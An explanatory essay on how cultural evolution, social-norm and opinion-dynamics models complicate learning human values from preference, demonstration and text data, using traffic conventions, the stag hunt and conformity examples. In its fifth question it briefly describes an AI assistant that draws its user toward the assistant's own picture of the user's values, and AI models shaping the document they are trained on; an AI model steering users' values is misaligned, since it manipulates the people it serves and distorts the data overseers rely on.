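# What models of cultural evolution and opinion dynamics imply for learning values from human data

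## How AI systems learn values from people, and why the history of those values matters

Value learning means inferring what people value from data about them, so that an AI system can act on those values. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems depend on it because nobody has managed to write down, in a form a computer can use, everything that makes an answer or action good. Instead, developers collect evidence from people, such as which of two answers a person picks, how a skilled person carries out a task, and what people have written.

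The choices recorded in that evidence depend on what people grew up with, whom they copied, what they expected others to approve of, and sometimes on accidents that nobody alive remembers. Researchers in several fields have built mathematical models of these processes, under names such as cultural evolution and opinion dynamics. The models are relevant to value learning because they describe how the data came about, which affects whether a system trained on them would end up with the values its developers wanted.

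The side of the road people drive on is a simple case. People drive on the right in about 165 countries and territories and on the left in about 75. Neither side is better in itself, but a driver who uses the wrong side for the country will probably kill somebody. Sweden switched from left to right on 3 September 1967.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and text

The best-known method of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to requests. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and use the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers is much easier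 than writing a good one.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, or scores, of the two options. The probability that people pick A is one half when the rewards are equal and about 73 per cent when A's reward is higher by 1.

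Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. In Sweden's October 1955 referendum on which side of the road to drive on, 2,139,996 people voted to stay on the left and 400,061 to move to the right, so the left won 84.2 per cent of the votes that named a side. If each vote counts as one comparison, the gap in reward that best fits the votes is the logarithm of the odds, ln(2,139,996 / 400,061), or about 1.68. Training a reward model for language works the same way on a larger scale. A neural network computes the reward r for any answer to any prompt, and training lowers the sum of −log P over all the choices people made, until the answers they picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.

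The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "deliberately minimal" because one can use it without believing that human values are a single number. Economists have long used the same formula as the binary logit model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a more general version in which a factor β multiplies the rewards. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with the higher reward. Choice data determine only the product of β and the gap, so a population with strong preferences that chooses inconsistently can produce the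 same data as one with mild preferences that chooses consistently.

The formula also implies that if people mostly prefer A to B and B to C, they mostly prefer A to C. But real choices are sometimes circular, with C preferred to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons.

A second source of evidence is demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would make their behaviour sensible. One common version assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its total reward. But as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, several distinct rewards can account for the same behaviour. Suppose a system watches traffic in Britain. The traffic would fit a reward for being on the left,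 being on the same side as everyone else, avoiding head-on collisions, or avoiding fines. No amount of British footage could distinguish these four rewards, but in France the first would favour driving on the left and the others would favour driving on the right.

The third source is text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have a language model predict enormous amounts of human writing. By learning to imitate this writing, the model picks up whatever it conveys about good and bad, along with its grammar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models also learn from it the roles that words such as "helpful" or "honest" play in human talk.

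Current systems mix these sources with others. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer "post-training" phase that also includes imitating good answers and practising on problems with checkable solutions. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, says that it pretrains them on public internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, and then trains them towards the values in a written constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training. So human comparisons are no longer the only way that values enter these systems. But the values in a document also have a history, because the people who wrote it got their values from somewhere.

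### Two assumptions about preferences

The expression r(A) has no term for the date or for other people. This reflects two assumptions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute to most alignment methods: that preferences are static (they do not change over time) and asocial (they do not depend on other people's preferences or on society's norms). They consider both assumptions reasonable when a system deals with a person over a short period and the matter can be separated from its social setting, but neither holds in general.

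Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right violated both the static and the asocial assumptions. On the evening of 2 September 1967, Swedish drivers preferred the left, and by breakfast the next day they preferred the right. A reward model with a fixed score for "left" would have gone from nearly perfect to dangerously wrong overnight, because other drivers had changed sides, even though nobody's taste had changed. A model with a score for "the side that others use" would have needed no correction, so in this case dropping the asocial assumption makes it possible to keep the static one. That will not always work, because preferences themselves can change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people adapt to what is available to them, learn, reflect, drift, or deliberately set out to change what they like.

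Lambert traces the assumption that preferences are static to tools from control engineering, where a reward is a fixed function of a situation and an action. Lambert also notes that human preferences drift constantly, perhaps even while someone is labelling a long series of examples. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly notes that values are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

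The labels are social from the outset, contrary to the asocial assumption. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often with little time. Developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and seldom what they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that RLHF teaches a system the standards for a particular role, not anyone's personal preferences. This is a fair defence of current practice, but it makes the origin of those standards more important, because raters usually adopt the standards they apply from other people.

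A related simplification is to use one r for everybody. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, trained reward models on simulated movement tasks in which the raters agreed about safety but differed about speed or direction, and the majority supplied ten times as much data as the rest. The learned rewards ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as all the raters did, but overrated the speed or direction the majority preferred. Lin and Brown also proved that once one group's share of the data passes a certain threshold, the learned ranking is that group's ranking. For example, if the data include ten British raters for every French one and don't record the country, the reward model will recommend driving on the left in Paris. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as a hidden rule of social choice. Collecting more comparisons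 between two answers would not expose it, because according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, such comparisons cannot identify the different types of rater. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

### Norms and the models that describe them

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it or to approve of it. A convention is a norm that solves a coordination problem with more than one workable solution. Driving on the left is a clear example. It is also an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by being the only one to change, since a driver who switched sides alone would risk a crash. Everyone driving on the right is another equilibrium.

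A person's private value is what they would favour if other people's behaviour and approval did not affect the choice. It can differ from what they do and from what they say. More than 90 per cent of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suits traffic on the right, and overtaking in these cars on narrow roads led to many head-on collisions. Most Swedish drivers therefore had a private reason to favour driving on the right. Yet they all drove on the left, and in 1955 voters backed staying on the left by five to one. The vote does not isolate private values either, because it also reflected habit and the trouble of switching. Norwegians, who already drove on the right, would presumably have voted to stay on the right.

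A process is path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on early or chance events. Okinawa drove on the left, like the rest of Japan, until June 1945, when it came under American control and had to switch to the right. It switched back in July 1978, six years after its return to Japan. Someone observing Okinawan traffic in 1970 would have learned very little about what Okinawans cared about, because the side they drove on was a result of the war.

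Several families of models describe how such patterns arise. Game-theoretic models of norms describe how people adjust to one another, which equilibrium the population reaches and how long it stays there. Models of conformity add social pressure to each person's reasons for choosing. In models of cultural transmission, values are traits that people copy from parents, peers and prestigious strangers, and some traits spread faster than others. In models of opinion dynamics, people revise their opinions after hearing those of others, and may end in agreement, in lasting disagreement or in separate camps. Urn models cover processes in which each early choice makes the same choice more likely later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) combines ideas from opinion dynamics and cultural evolution to model a population that includes both users and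 their AI assistants.

### Four things a learner might recover

Whether data are good enough depends on what they are for. A source of data is a sound target, under a stated standard, if a learner would recover from it the values that the learner's designers intend. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals for an AI system, including people's revealed preferences, their informed preferences, their interests and moral values. Four standards matter most for judging data.

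The least demanding goal is to forecast behaviour. Footage of Swedish roads from the summer of 1967 was an excellent guide to the following week's traffic until the morning the country switched to driving on the right. Behaviour can be forecast without a theory of why people act as they do, as long as conditions stay the same.

The same footage is nearly useless for learning drivers' private values, because those who would have preferred to drive on the right behaved identically to those who would have preferred the left.

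A designer might instead want the values that people would hold on reflection, with better information and clearer reasoning. We cannot tell from the ballots in Sweden's 1955 referendum whether Swedes would have voted differently after weighing the overtaking accidents or the fact that all their neighbours drove on the right. Gabriel points out that a learner with this aim has to correct the choices it observes with a filter that does not come from the data. He also raises David Hume's objection that a fully informed and consistent person may still want to do harm.

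Finally, a designer might want correct values, meaning those that people ought to hold whether or not they do. Gabriel argues that one cannot work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, since they could be mistaken. He cites Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities may come to accept deprivation and ask for little. A system that learned from their choices would infer that they needed little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for value alignment, partly for this reason.

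A norm with an arbitrary origin can still be a good guide. Nobody can justify the British rule by pointing to some merit of driving on the left, but everyone in Britain ought to follow it because others do and lives depend on it. Local behaviour is therefore about the best evidence of how to drive in Britain today, even by the standard of correct values, but it is no evidence of which side a new settlement should choose. A reward model that stores only "left: good" makes it easy to apply the British rule to the new settlement by mistake.

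Developers often choose a standard implicitly when they choose a method. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that inverse reinforcement learning is meant to learn revealed preferences, while methods that try to correct for people's cognitive biases come closer to learning informed ones.

### Five questions about any process that shapes values

Each family of models explains the origins of present behaviour differently. Whether that behaviour is a sound target for learning values depends on the answers to five questions.

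1. Do choices reveal private values? They do when people choose for their own reasons and do so reasonably well. On the road they do not, because expectations about others settle the matter before taste has any say.

2. Would a different start have led to the same place? If every plausible history ends with the same norm, the norm probably reflects something lasting about people or their circumstances. If not, as with the side of the road, part of what a learner picks up is a record of accidents.

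3. Does the process favour values that are better by some stated standard? Traffic rules that cause crashes tend not to last, so there is some pressure towards rules that work. That pressure gives no reason to prefer left to right. For other values one has to ask what the process rewards, since a value may spread because it is easy to copy or because powerful people hold it.

4. Do values hold still while a system learns them? Sweden gave four years' notice, from the parliamentary decision in 1963 to the change itself. Most changes in values come without a date, and old data then mix with new.

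5. Is the learner outside the process it observes? A camera that counts cars does not move them. A personal assistant may well move its user: in the model that Tomašev and colleagues built, the assistant forms a picture of the user's values and also draws the user towards that picture. Influence can run through the training material too. The list of authors of *Claude’s Constitution*, the document from which Claude models are to learn their values, includes several Claude models.

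## Theory: how norms and conventions arise and persist

Driving on the left is no better or worse than driving on the right, so a learner that copies local drivers loses nothing. The harder case is a convention that everybody follows although another would suit everybody better. Game theorists study such cases with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes two people to catch, or a hare, which takes one. The table gives the payoff to the hunter choosing the row.

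| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 2 |

Everyone hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hare. If a share p of the other hunters hunt stag, the expected payoff is 4p from hunting stag and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from hunting hare. Hunting stag is therefore better only when p is above two thirds.

Stag is the payoff-dominant convention, meaning that everyone does better under it. Hare is the risk-dominant convention, because a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either expects a payoff of 2.5 from hare and 2 from stag.

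### How a population settles on a convention

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes the standard four-step model of how a population arrives at one of two conventions.

1. People meet at random, usually more often with neighbours than with strangers, and play the game.
2. Now and then somebody reconsiders what to do. Not knowing how the whole society behaves, they go by a sample of what others did recently.
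3. They choose the best response to that sample. A hunter who remembers six recent partners will hunt stag only if at least five of them did.
4. Occasionally they do something else, through inattention, curiosity, odd beliefs or some private reason that the model leaves out.

The people in this model pursue goals but have little foresight. They adapt to what others do without trying to influence it. Young thinks this assumption is reasonable for large populations, where one person can rarely change the outcome, but less reasonable for a village where an elder can set a public example. Even there, he adds, prominent people may be the least willing to try to influence others, because they have the most to lose if they fail.

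There are two common ways to model the deviations in step 4. One gives everybody a small fixed chance of choosing at random. The other is the logit choice model, in which costly deviations are rarer than cheap ones:

P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

Here U(x) is the payoff from action x given what others are doing, and the sum runs over all available actions. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β multiplying the rewards, except that the reward for an action now depends on what everyone else does.

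Deviations let the population move from any state to any other, given enough time, whereas without them the first convention to arise would last forever. The shares of time the population spends in each state over the very long run make up the ergodic distribution, which therefore doesn't depend on where the population started. When deviations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in one state, or in a few tied ones, which Young and others call stochastically stable.

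*History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 1998) uses a simplified version that can be worked out by hand. In each period every person has a 10 per cent chance of trying the other action, and then everyone switches to whichever action has the higher payoff against the resulting mix. In a village of ten hunters, at least four must try hare in the same period to upset the stag convention, which has a probability of about 1.3 per cent. At least seven must try stag to upset the hare convention, which has a probability of about 1 in 110,000. A spell of stag hunting therefore lasts 78 periods on average, and a spell of hare hunting about 110,000. The village spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time hunting hare, with a payoff of 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get by all hunting stag.

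### What the process maximises

Games like this one have a shortcut called a potential function. It assigns a number to every combination of actions, so that when one person changes action, the number changes by the same amount as that person's payoff. In the stag hunt it can be 0 for a mismatched pair, 1 for a pair hunting stag and 2 for a pair hunting hare. Switching from hare to stag when the other person hunts stag raises a person's payoff by 1 (from 3 to 4), and switching from stag to hare when the other person hunts hare raises it by 2 (from 0 to 2).

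Adding up the pairs, weighted by how much each pair interacts, gives the potential ρ of the whole population. Young shows that under the logit rule, when people respond to what others did in the previous period, the long-run probability of a state x is

μ(x) = exp(βρ(x)) / Σ exp(βρ(y))

where the sum now runs over all possible states. The stochastically stable states are those with the highest potential. But potential counts only what people gain by changing alone, and leaves out what they would gain by changing together. Hare hunting has twice the potential of stag hunting and half the payoff. Young points out that in any symmetric game of this kind, with two players and two actions, the potential is highest where everyone plays the risk-dominant action, whether or not that is best for them.

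Private values have some effect on the outcome. Young's version lets each person enjoy an action for its own sake and adds that enjoyment to the potential. If every villager gets an extra v from hunting stag, whatever the others do, stag becomes the long-run convention once v exceeds 0.5. At v = 0.4, the village still spends most of its time hunting hare, even though every villager likes hunting stag better and would earn more under the stag convention.

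### Persistence, tipping and local custom

Young draws several predictions from the model that don't depend on the details of the game. One is that norms persist after the reasons for them have gone. The American social security system originally encouraged people to retire at 65, an age that came from the German pension system Bismarck devised in the 1880s. A change in the law in the early 1960s made the expected benefits roughly equal for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but retirements still bunched at 65 until well into the 1990s.

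Norms tend to persist for long periods and then change quickly, because once the share of people behaving differently passes a tipping point, the rest follow. In the stag hunt, the tipping point depends on the direction of change. Hunters abandon a stag convention once more than a third of them have switched to hare, but they abandon a hare convention only once more than two thirds have switched to stag. Foot binding in China, for example, lasted for centuries and then disappeared almost entirely within a generation.

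A norm also makes people look more alike than they are, an effect Young calls compression. In a village where everyone hunts hare, a hunter gives up 2 by going after stag. Anyone whose private liking for stag is worth less than 2 will usually hunt hare, so villagers who love stag hunting behave much like those who hate it. Hedge funds of every size long charged a performance fee of 20 per cent of profits. Alfred Winslow Jones, who invented hedge funds in the 1940s, justified the fee by saying that Phoenician merchants had charged it. Someone trying to infer individual managers' worth from their fees would have learned very little.

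Separate communities can settle on different norms by chance, even though people within each community mostly conform. But the differences are not always arbitrary. Treatment of some medical conditions varies between American regions by more than costs or available technology can explain. Young describes a model by Burke and colleagues in which doctors weigh how well a treatment suits the patient against how often their local colleagues use it. Each region tends to settle on the treatment that is best for its most common type of patient, and doctors also give it to some patients whom another treatment would suit better. A learner that copied local doctors would learn what suits the typical local patient but apply it too widely. Copying might still be the right policy, because doctors become skilled at the treatment they use most, and a patient may be better off with the second-best treatment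 done well than with the best one done badly.

### How long the long run takes

These results suggest that the long-run convention can be predicted from the payoffs without knowing the history. That would be useful for value learning, since a norm that arises from every starting point at least reflects something lasting about people's situation. However, a population may take a long time to reach that convention.

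Sandholm calculated how long a population of 200 would take to leave its less stable convention if, as in the stag hunt, more than a third had to deviate at once to upset it. With the same 10 per cent chance of experimenting, it would take 6.57 × 10^18 periods on average, or about 200 billion years at one period per second. In practice, a village of 200 would go on hunting whichever animal it started with, stag or hare, for ever. The starting convention matters even more in a growing population. Sandholm and Pauzner found that if a population grows, even extremely slowly, and experiments are rare enough, it will almost certainly keep its first convention permanently.

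Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, had already concluded that history largely determines what people do in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but also found that this can change when people interact only with a few neighbours.

In a simple example, twelve stag hunters live around a lake, and each hunts only with the neighbours on either side. If two adjacent hunters try hare at the same time, the people next to them now have one neighbour hunting each animal. They switch to hare too, because half is less than the two thirds needed to make stag the better choice. The change spreads by two people per period, so the whole lake has switched within five more periods. Two deviations would be enough even around a lake of a million people, though the change would take longer. Getting back to stag would take simultaneous deviations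 by at least half the population. Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* confirms that, for networks in general, change is slow where people are well connected and fast where links are sparse and local.

Frequent deviations can also shorten the wait, even when everyone interacts with everyone else. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, measured noise by the share of people who would depart from a convention that all the others followed. Below a critical level of noise, the wait grows exponentially with population size, but above that level it has an upper limit that does not depend on size. If about 12 per cent or more depart, the population moves quickly to the risk-dominant convention, however slight its advantage. If about 5 per cent depart and the advantage is large enough, the move typically takes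 20 to 50 decisions per person.

One can apply their method to the stag hunt. If a share h of a large village hunts hare, hare pays 3h − 1 more than stag, so the probability that a hunter chooses hare is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(3h − 1)))

A stag convention can last only if this probability equals h for some small h, so that the number of hare hunters stays low. If 4 per cent of hunters would hunt hare when everyone else hunts stag, such an h exists, and stag hunting could last longer than any human society. If 5 per cent would, no such h exists, and stag hunting would disappear after each hunter had made a few dozen decisions.

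Nobody knows real rates of deviation to that precision. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, cite a laboratory experiment by Mäs and Nax in which 96 per cent of decisions were best responses, which would put the stag hunt very near the dividing line. The rate also varies with how much payoff people lose by deviating. Young acknowledges that the models usually hold the rate constant, whereas in experiments it can start high and then change as people succeed or fail in coordinating. So the theory does not settle whether payoffs or history produced a given norm. That depends on who meets whom and how often people deviate, and a learner usually has data on neither.

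The village can also reach the better convention. Sandholm discusses a variant of the lakeside model, adapted from Goyal and Janssen, in which people can prepare for both actions for a slightly lower payoff, much as someone might learn two languages. A hunter with one neighbour of each kind then prepares for both. Once both neighbours are willing to hunt stag, that hunter can stop preparing for hare, and the better convention takes over the village. Talking helps less than one might expect, because a hare hunter earns 3 when the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so every hunter has a reason to urge others to hunt stag, whatever they plan to do themselves. Some evolutionary models with communication do lead to the better convention, but the wait again grows exponentially with the population.

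### Conventions that favour one side

In the stag hunt, all players prefer the same outcome. But many norms divide a gain between groups, such as landlords and tenants, and each group would prefer a different norm. Young showed in earlier work that if deviations are purely random, the long-run convention in these cases is efficient and gives the worst-off group a good payoff relative to the most that group could get.

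Hwang and colleagues doubt that people break unequal norms at random. They cite an experiment by Lim and Neary in which subjects deviated about 2 per cent of the time when the best response was also the action they preferred, and about 21 per cent of the time when it was not. In Hwang and colleagues' own model, most people who deviate would gain if the norm changed.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant each get 3 under an equal contract, while an unequal contract gives the landlord 4 and the tenant 1. If they insist on different contracts, both get nothing. Landlords will accept the equal contract once more than four sevenths of tenants insist on it, and tenants will accept the unequal one once more than three quarters of landlords insist on it. With ten people on each side, six tenants could overturn the unequal contract, but it would take eight landlords to overturn the equal one, so the equal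 contract is more stable. With 100 tenants and ten landlords, it takes 58 tenants acting at once to end the unequal contract and still only eight landlords to end the equal one. If everyone is equally likely to rebel, the unequal contract prevails in the long run, although it yields 5 in total instead of 6. Having more tenants makes the unequal contract harder to overturn because they act independently. The model doesn't include unions, which could change this result.

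### Norms that people enforce by punishment

Conventions like these sustain themselves because anyone who breaks one alone is worse off. Other norms, such as sharing a catch or fighting a duel, require people to act against their immediate interest, so other people's disapproval or punishment has to outweigh the gain from breaking the norm.

Suppose that obeying a rule lowers a person's payoff by 1, and that each of 30 neighbours will lower the payoff of anyone who breaks it by 0.1. Breaking the rule saves 1 but loses 3, so people obey. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's payoff too. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that those who punish provide a public good, so others can benefit without punishing anyone. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that this problem can be solved if people also punish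 those who fail to punish, because obeying the rule and enforcing it are then both in everyone's interest.

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* matters for value learning because its argument doesn't depend on what a rule requires. The same penalties could sustain a rule to share meat or a rule never to share it. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can stabilise. According to a history that Young cites, duelling in France survived nine attempts to ban it in the nineteenth century because a gentleman who declined a challenge lost his honour. A learner that inferred values from a duellist's behaviour might conclude that he cared little for his life.

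Defenders of a theory called cultural group selection reply that groups compete. If punishment can stabilise many different norms, different groups will end up with different ones, and groups whose norms help them cooperate will tend to displace the others. On this view, norms that help groups cooperate are more likely to survive than other norms that punishment could support. Groups can compete without violence, because people can also copy a successful group or move to it. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* provides some experimental support. It found that people whose group was competing with another spent more on punishing members who failed to cooperate, but no more on punishing members who did.

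Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that groups compete but questions whether people enforce whatever norms they inherit. He argues that people evaluate norms and, where they can, reshape them to suit themselves. Since people often do well when their group does well, this can also produce norms that benefit the group. The argument gives less reason to think a norm benefits the group when some members had no power to reshape it.

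Smith also notes that people's behaviour can differ from the norms they state. Mukogodo parents in Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably adopted from higher-status neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters. A system trained on their statements would learn the opposite preference from one trained on their behaviour.

Even where group competition works as its defenders describe, it favours norms according to whether they help a group grow, attract imitators or defeat its rivals. Smith's clearest examples of this include the colonisation of the Americas. Field evidence is needed to establish how strongly and how fast such competition acts on norms.

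### What a learner would recover from the hunters

If β is 4, deviations are rare enough for either convention to last. In a large village that hunts hare, hunters then choose hare about 99.97 per cent of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices will score hare about 2 higher than stag after allowing for β. In a second village with identical people and payoffs but a stag convention, hunters choose stag about 98 per cent of the time, and a model trained on their choices will score stag about 1 higher. Each model's scores are the right guide for a newcomer to its own village, since someone who hunted stag among hare hunters, for example, would come home with nothing.

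A more careful learner would record what the other hunters were doing, just as a learner on Swedish roads could have scored "the side that others use". With data from both villages, it would find that stag is worth 1 more than hare among stag hunters and that hare is worth 2 more than stag among hare hunters. It could then advise newcomers to either village and predict what would happen if many hunters switched prey at once.

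The learner still could not work out which village was better off. In a different game, two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. The gain from switching is always the same as in the stag hunt, so people would make the same choices with the same probabilities, but here the hare convention is better for everybody. Kreindler and Young use this equivalence to replace any symmetric two-action coordination game with a simpler one that produces the same behaviour. The equivalence also means that a learner cannot tell from any number of observed hunting decisions whether the hare hunters have the better or the worse convention. Hunters never get to choose between everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare, so someone would have to ask them which they would prefer.

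## Theory: what choices reveal when people conform

Hunters have a practical reason to do what their neighbours do, because catching a stag takes two. But people also conform when they have no practical reason to. An office worker may wear a tie because everyone else does, even if they could do the job equally well without one. How much that choice reveals about the worker's own taste depends on how strongly they want to conform.

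### A choice rule with a term for other people

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, added a wish to conform to the logit choice model. Count going without a tie as +1 and wearing one as −1, and let m be the average choice that people expect among their colleagues. Then m is 1 if nobody wears a tie, 0 if half do and −1 if everybody does. The probability that someone goes without a tie is

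P(no tie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b(h + Jm)))

Here h is the private utility of going without a tie, J is the strength of the wish to conform, and b is responsiveness, or how closely choices follow utility. The factor of 2 arises because the two options are coded two units apart. If J is 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Brock and Durlauf assume that people's expectations about one another are correct. In a large office where everyone has the same h, the average choice must then satisfy

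m = tanh(bh + bJm)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Any m that solves the equation is an equilibrium, because if people expect it, their choices produce it.

If bJ is below 1, there is only one solution, with the same sign as h. Conformity then exaggerates the majority's taste but does not reverse it. For example, with b = 1, h = 0.1 and J = 0.5, about 60 per cent of people go without a tie, compared with 55 per cent if they ignored one another. If bJ is above 1 and h is close enough to zero, there are three solutions. The highest and lowest are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point.

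The following example uses invented numbers and is not from Brock and Durlauf. A company has large offices in Leeds and York, with identical staff. Both offices have b = 1, h = 0.1 and J = 1.5, but they have settled at different equilibria.

| | Leeds | York |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice m | 0.894 | −0.801 |
| Share without a tie | 95% | 10% |
| Log-odds of going without a tie | 2.88 | −2.20 |
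| Private log-odds (2bh) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A learner that ignores conformity will treat the observed log-odds as a measure of the staff's taste. In Leeds it will overestimate their dislike of ties by a factor of about fourteen, and in York it will infer that they like ties. The tipping point between the two customs is at about 40 per cent of staff going without a tie.

With J = 1.5, York's custom can last only if private opinion is fairly evenly divided. The lower equilibrium disappears once h exceeds about 0.21, the level at which 60 per cent of people would go without a tie if left alone. But with J = 3, people could go on wearing ties even if more than 90 per cent of them would privately rather not.

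Given enough time, chance deviations favour Leeds's custom. *Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Durlauf and colleagues, 2010) cites work showing that in versions of the model where people revise their choices over time, the population spends most of its time near the equilibrium with the highest average utility. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the payoffs favoured the worse convention. In a large office, reaching Leeds's custom could again take far too long to matter.

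### Preference falsification

If each employee has a settled taste in ties, about 45 per cent of the York staff wear one although they would rather not, and about 40 per cent of the Leeds staff go without although they would rather wear one. A York employee who dislikes ties but praises them when the manager asks is engaging in preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea in a 1995 book. According to a summary of his definition in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a paper on search systems, preference falsification differs from a white lie because it leaves the speaker worse off, and from self-deception because it comes from conforming to what the majority seems to want.

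*Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) notes that preference falsification can bias both polls and the traces people leave online, often together with mistaken beliefs about what others think. In Saudi Arabia, for instance, most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Brock and Durlauf's assumption of correct expectations does not rule out such mistakes, because staff in York can know how many colleagues wear ties while misjudging how many like wearing them.

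A learner can allow for the pressure to conform if its model of people's choices includes that pressure. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) models people who take turns endorsing one of two accounts of who was responsible for a harm. Each person has some private evidence and sees the earlier endorsements. Endorsing the true account is worth 1, and endorsing the socially favoured account earns an extra v, whether or not it is true. People therefore endorse the other account only if they think the probability that it is true is at least (1 + v)/2. If v is 0.4, that threshold is 70 per cent, so somebody who is 65 per cent sure that the favoured account is false will still endorse it.

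The reward makes endorsements of the favoured account weaker evidence and endorsements of the other account stronger evidence. In the same way, someone who goes without a tie in York reveals more about their taste than someone who does so in Leeds. But once the earlier endorsements point strongly enough one way, everyone endorses the same account whatever their private evidence, so further endorsements add no information.

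Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a bigger reward makes a false consensus more likely if strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence. Otherwise, a modest increase in the reward can make one less likely, because each endorsement of the favoured account becomes less persuasive, so it takes more of them to start a consensus.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

With a million employees in each office, a learner could estimate the shares in Leeds and York very precisely but could not determine why they differ. The staff may have the same tastes and conform, or they may not conform at all, with h at 1.44 in Leeds and −1.10 in York. Both explanations give exactly the same probabilities. Blume and colleagues show that an explanation without conformity will always fit if groups can differ without limit in ways that nobody has recorded.

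The economist Charles Manski calls a related difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who watches a person and a mirror image move together cannot tell from the movements alone whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. Manski (2006) points out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that no number of observations would help, because the observer needs some knowledge of optics and of people. He distinguishes statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets.

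The problem can arise even when groups have no hidden differences. Suppose researchers score how formally employees dress and find that the score rises by 1 point with each year of an employee's own age, and by another point with each year of the office's average age. People may dress up for older colleagues, whatever those colleagues wear. Or colleagues' ages may not matter in themselves, but people may match half of any rise in their colleagues' average formality. In that case, if everyone were a year older, the average score would rise by 2 points, 1 from age and 1 from copying.

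An office's average formality would then depend only on its average age, so no amount of data on ages and clothes could distinguish the two explanations. But if the company persuaded half the staff to dress down, the other half would follow only if people copy one another.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, adds that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whose example people follow. Staff in York, for instance, might follow their managers, clients or friends. Researchers usually pick a comparison group without offering evidence, and seldom ask whether people observe that group's behaviour.

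It is also hard to tell whether friends influence each other, because people choose their friends. If Joey jumps off a bridge and then his friend Ian does, Ian may have copied Joey, or they may have become friends because both like thrills. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that observation alone cannot separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of his hidden traits, and therefore of Ian's, because friends tend to be similar. Since Ian's traits affect what he does, Joey's behaviour helps to predict Ian's even if Ian never copies him.

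Researchers have tried to get round this. One team matched users of a messaging service on 46 characteristics, then compared those whose friends had adopted a new product with those whose friends had not. A hidden trait could still have affected both friendship and adoption. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) concludes that controlling for every source of homophily is generally impossible without extremely rich and expensive data. Others looked at one-sided friendships, expecting influence to run mainly from the person named as a friend to the person who named them. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who never influenced one another, and in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, apparent influence still ran mainly in that direction.

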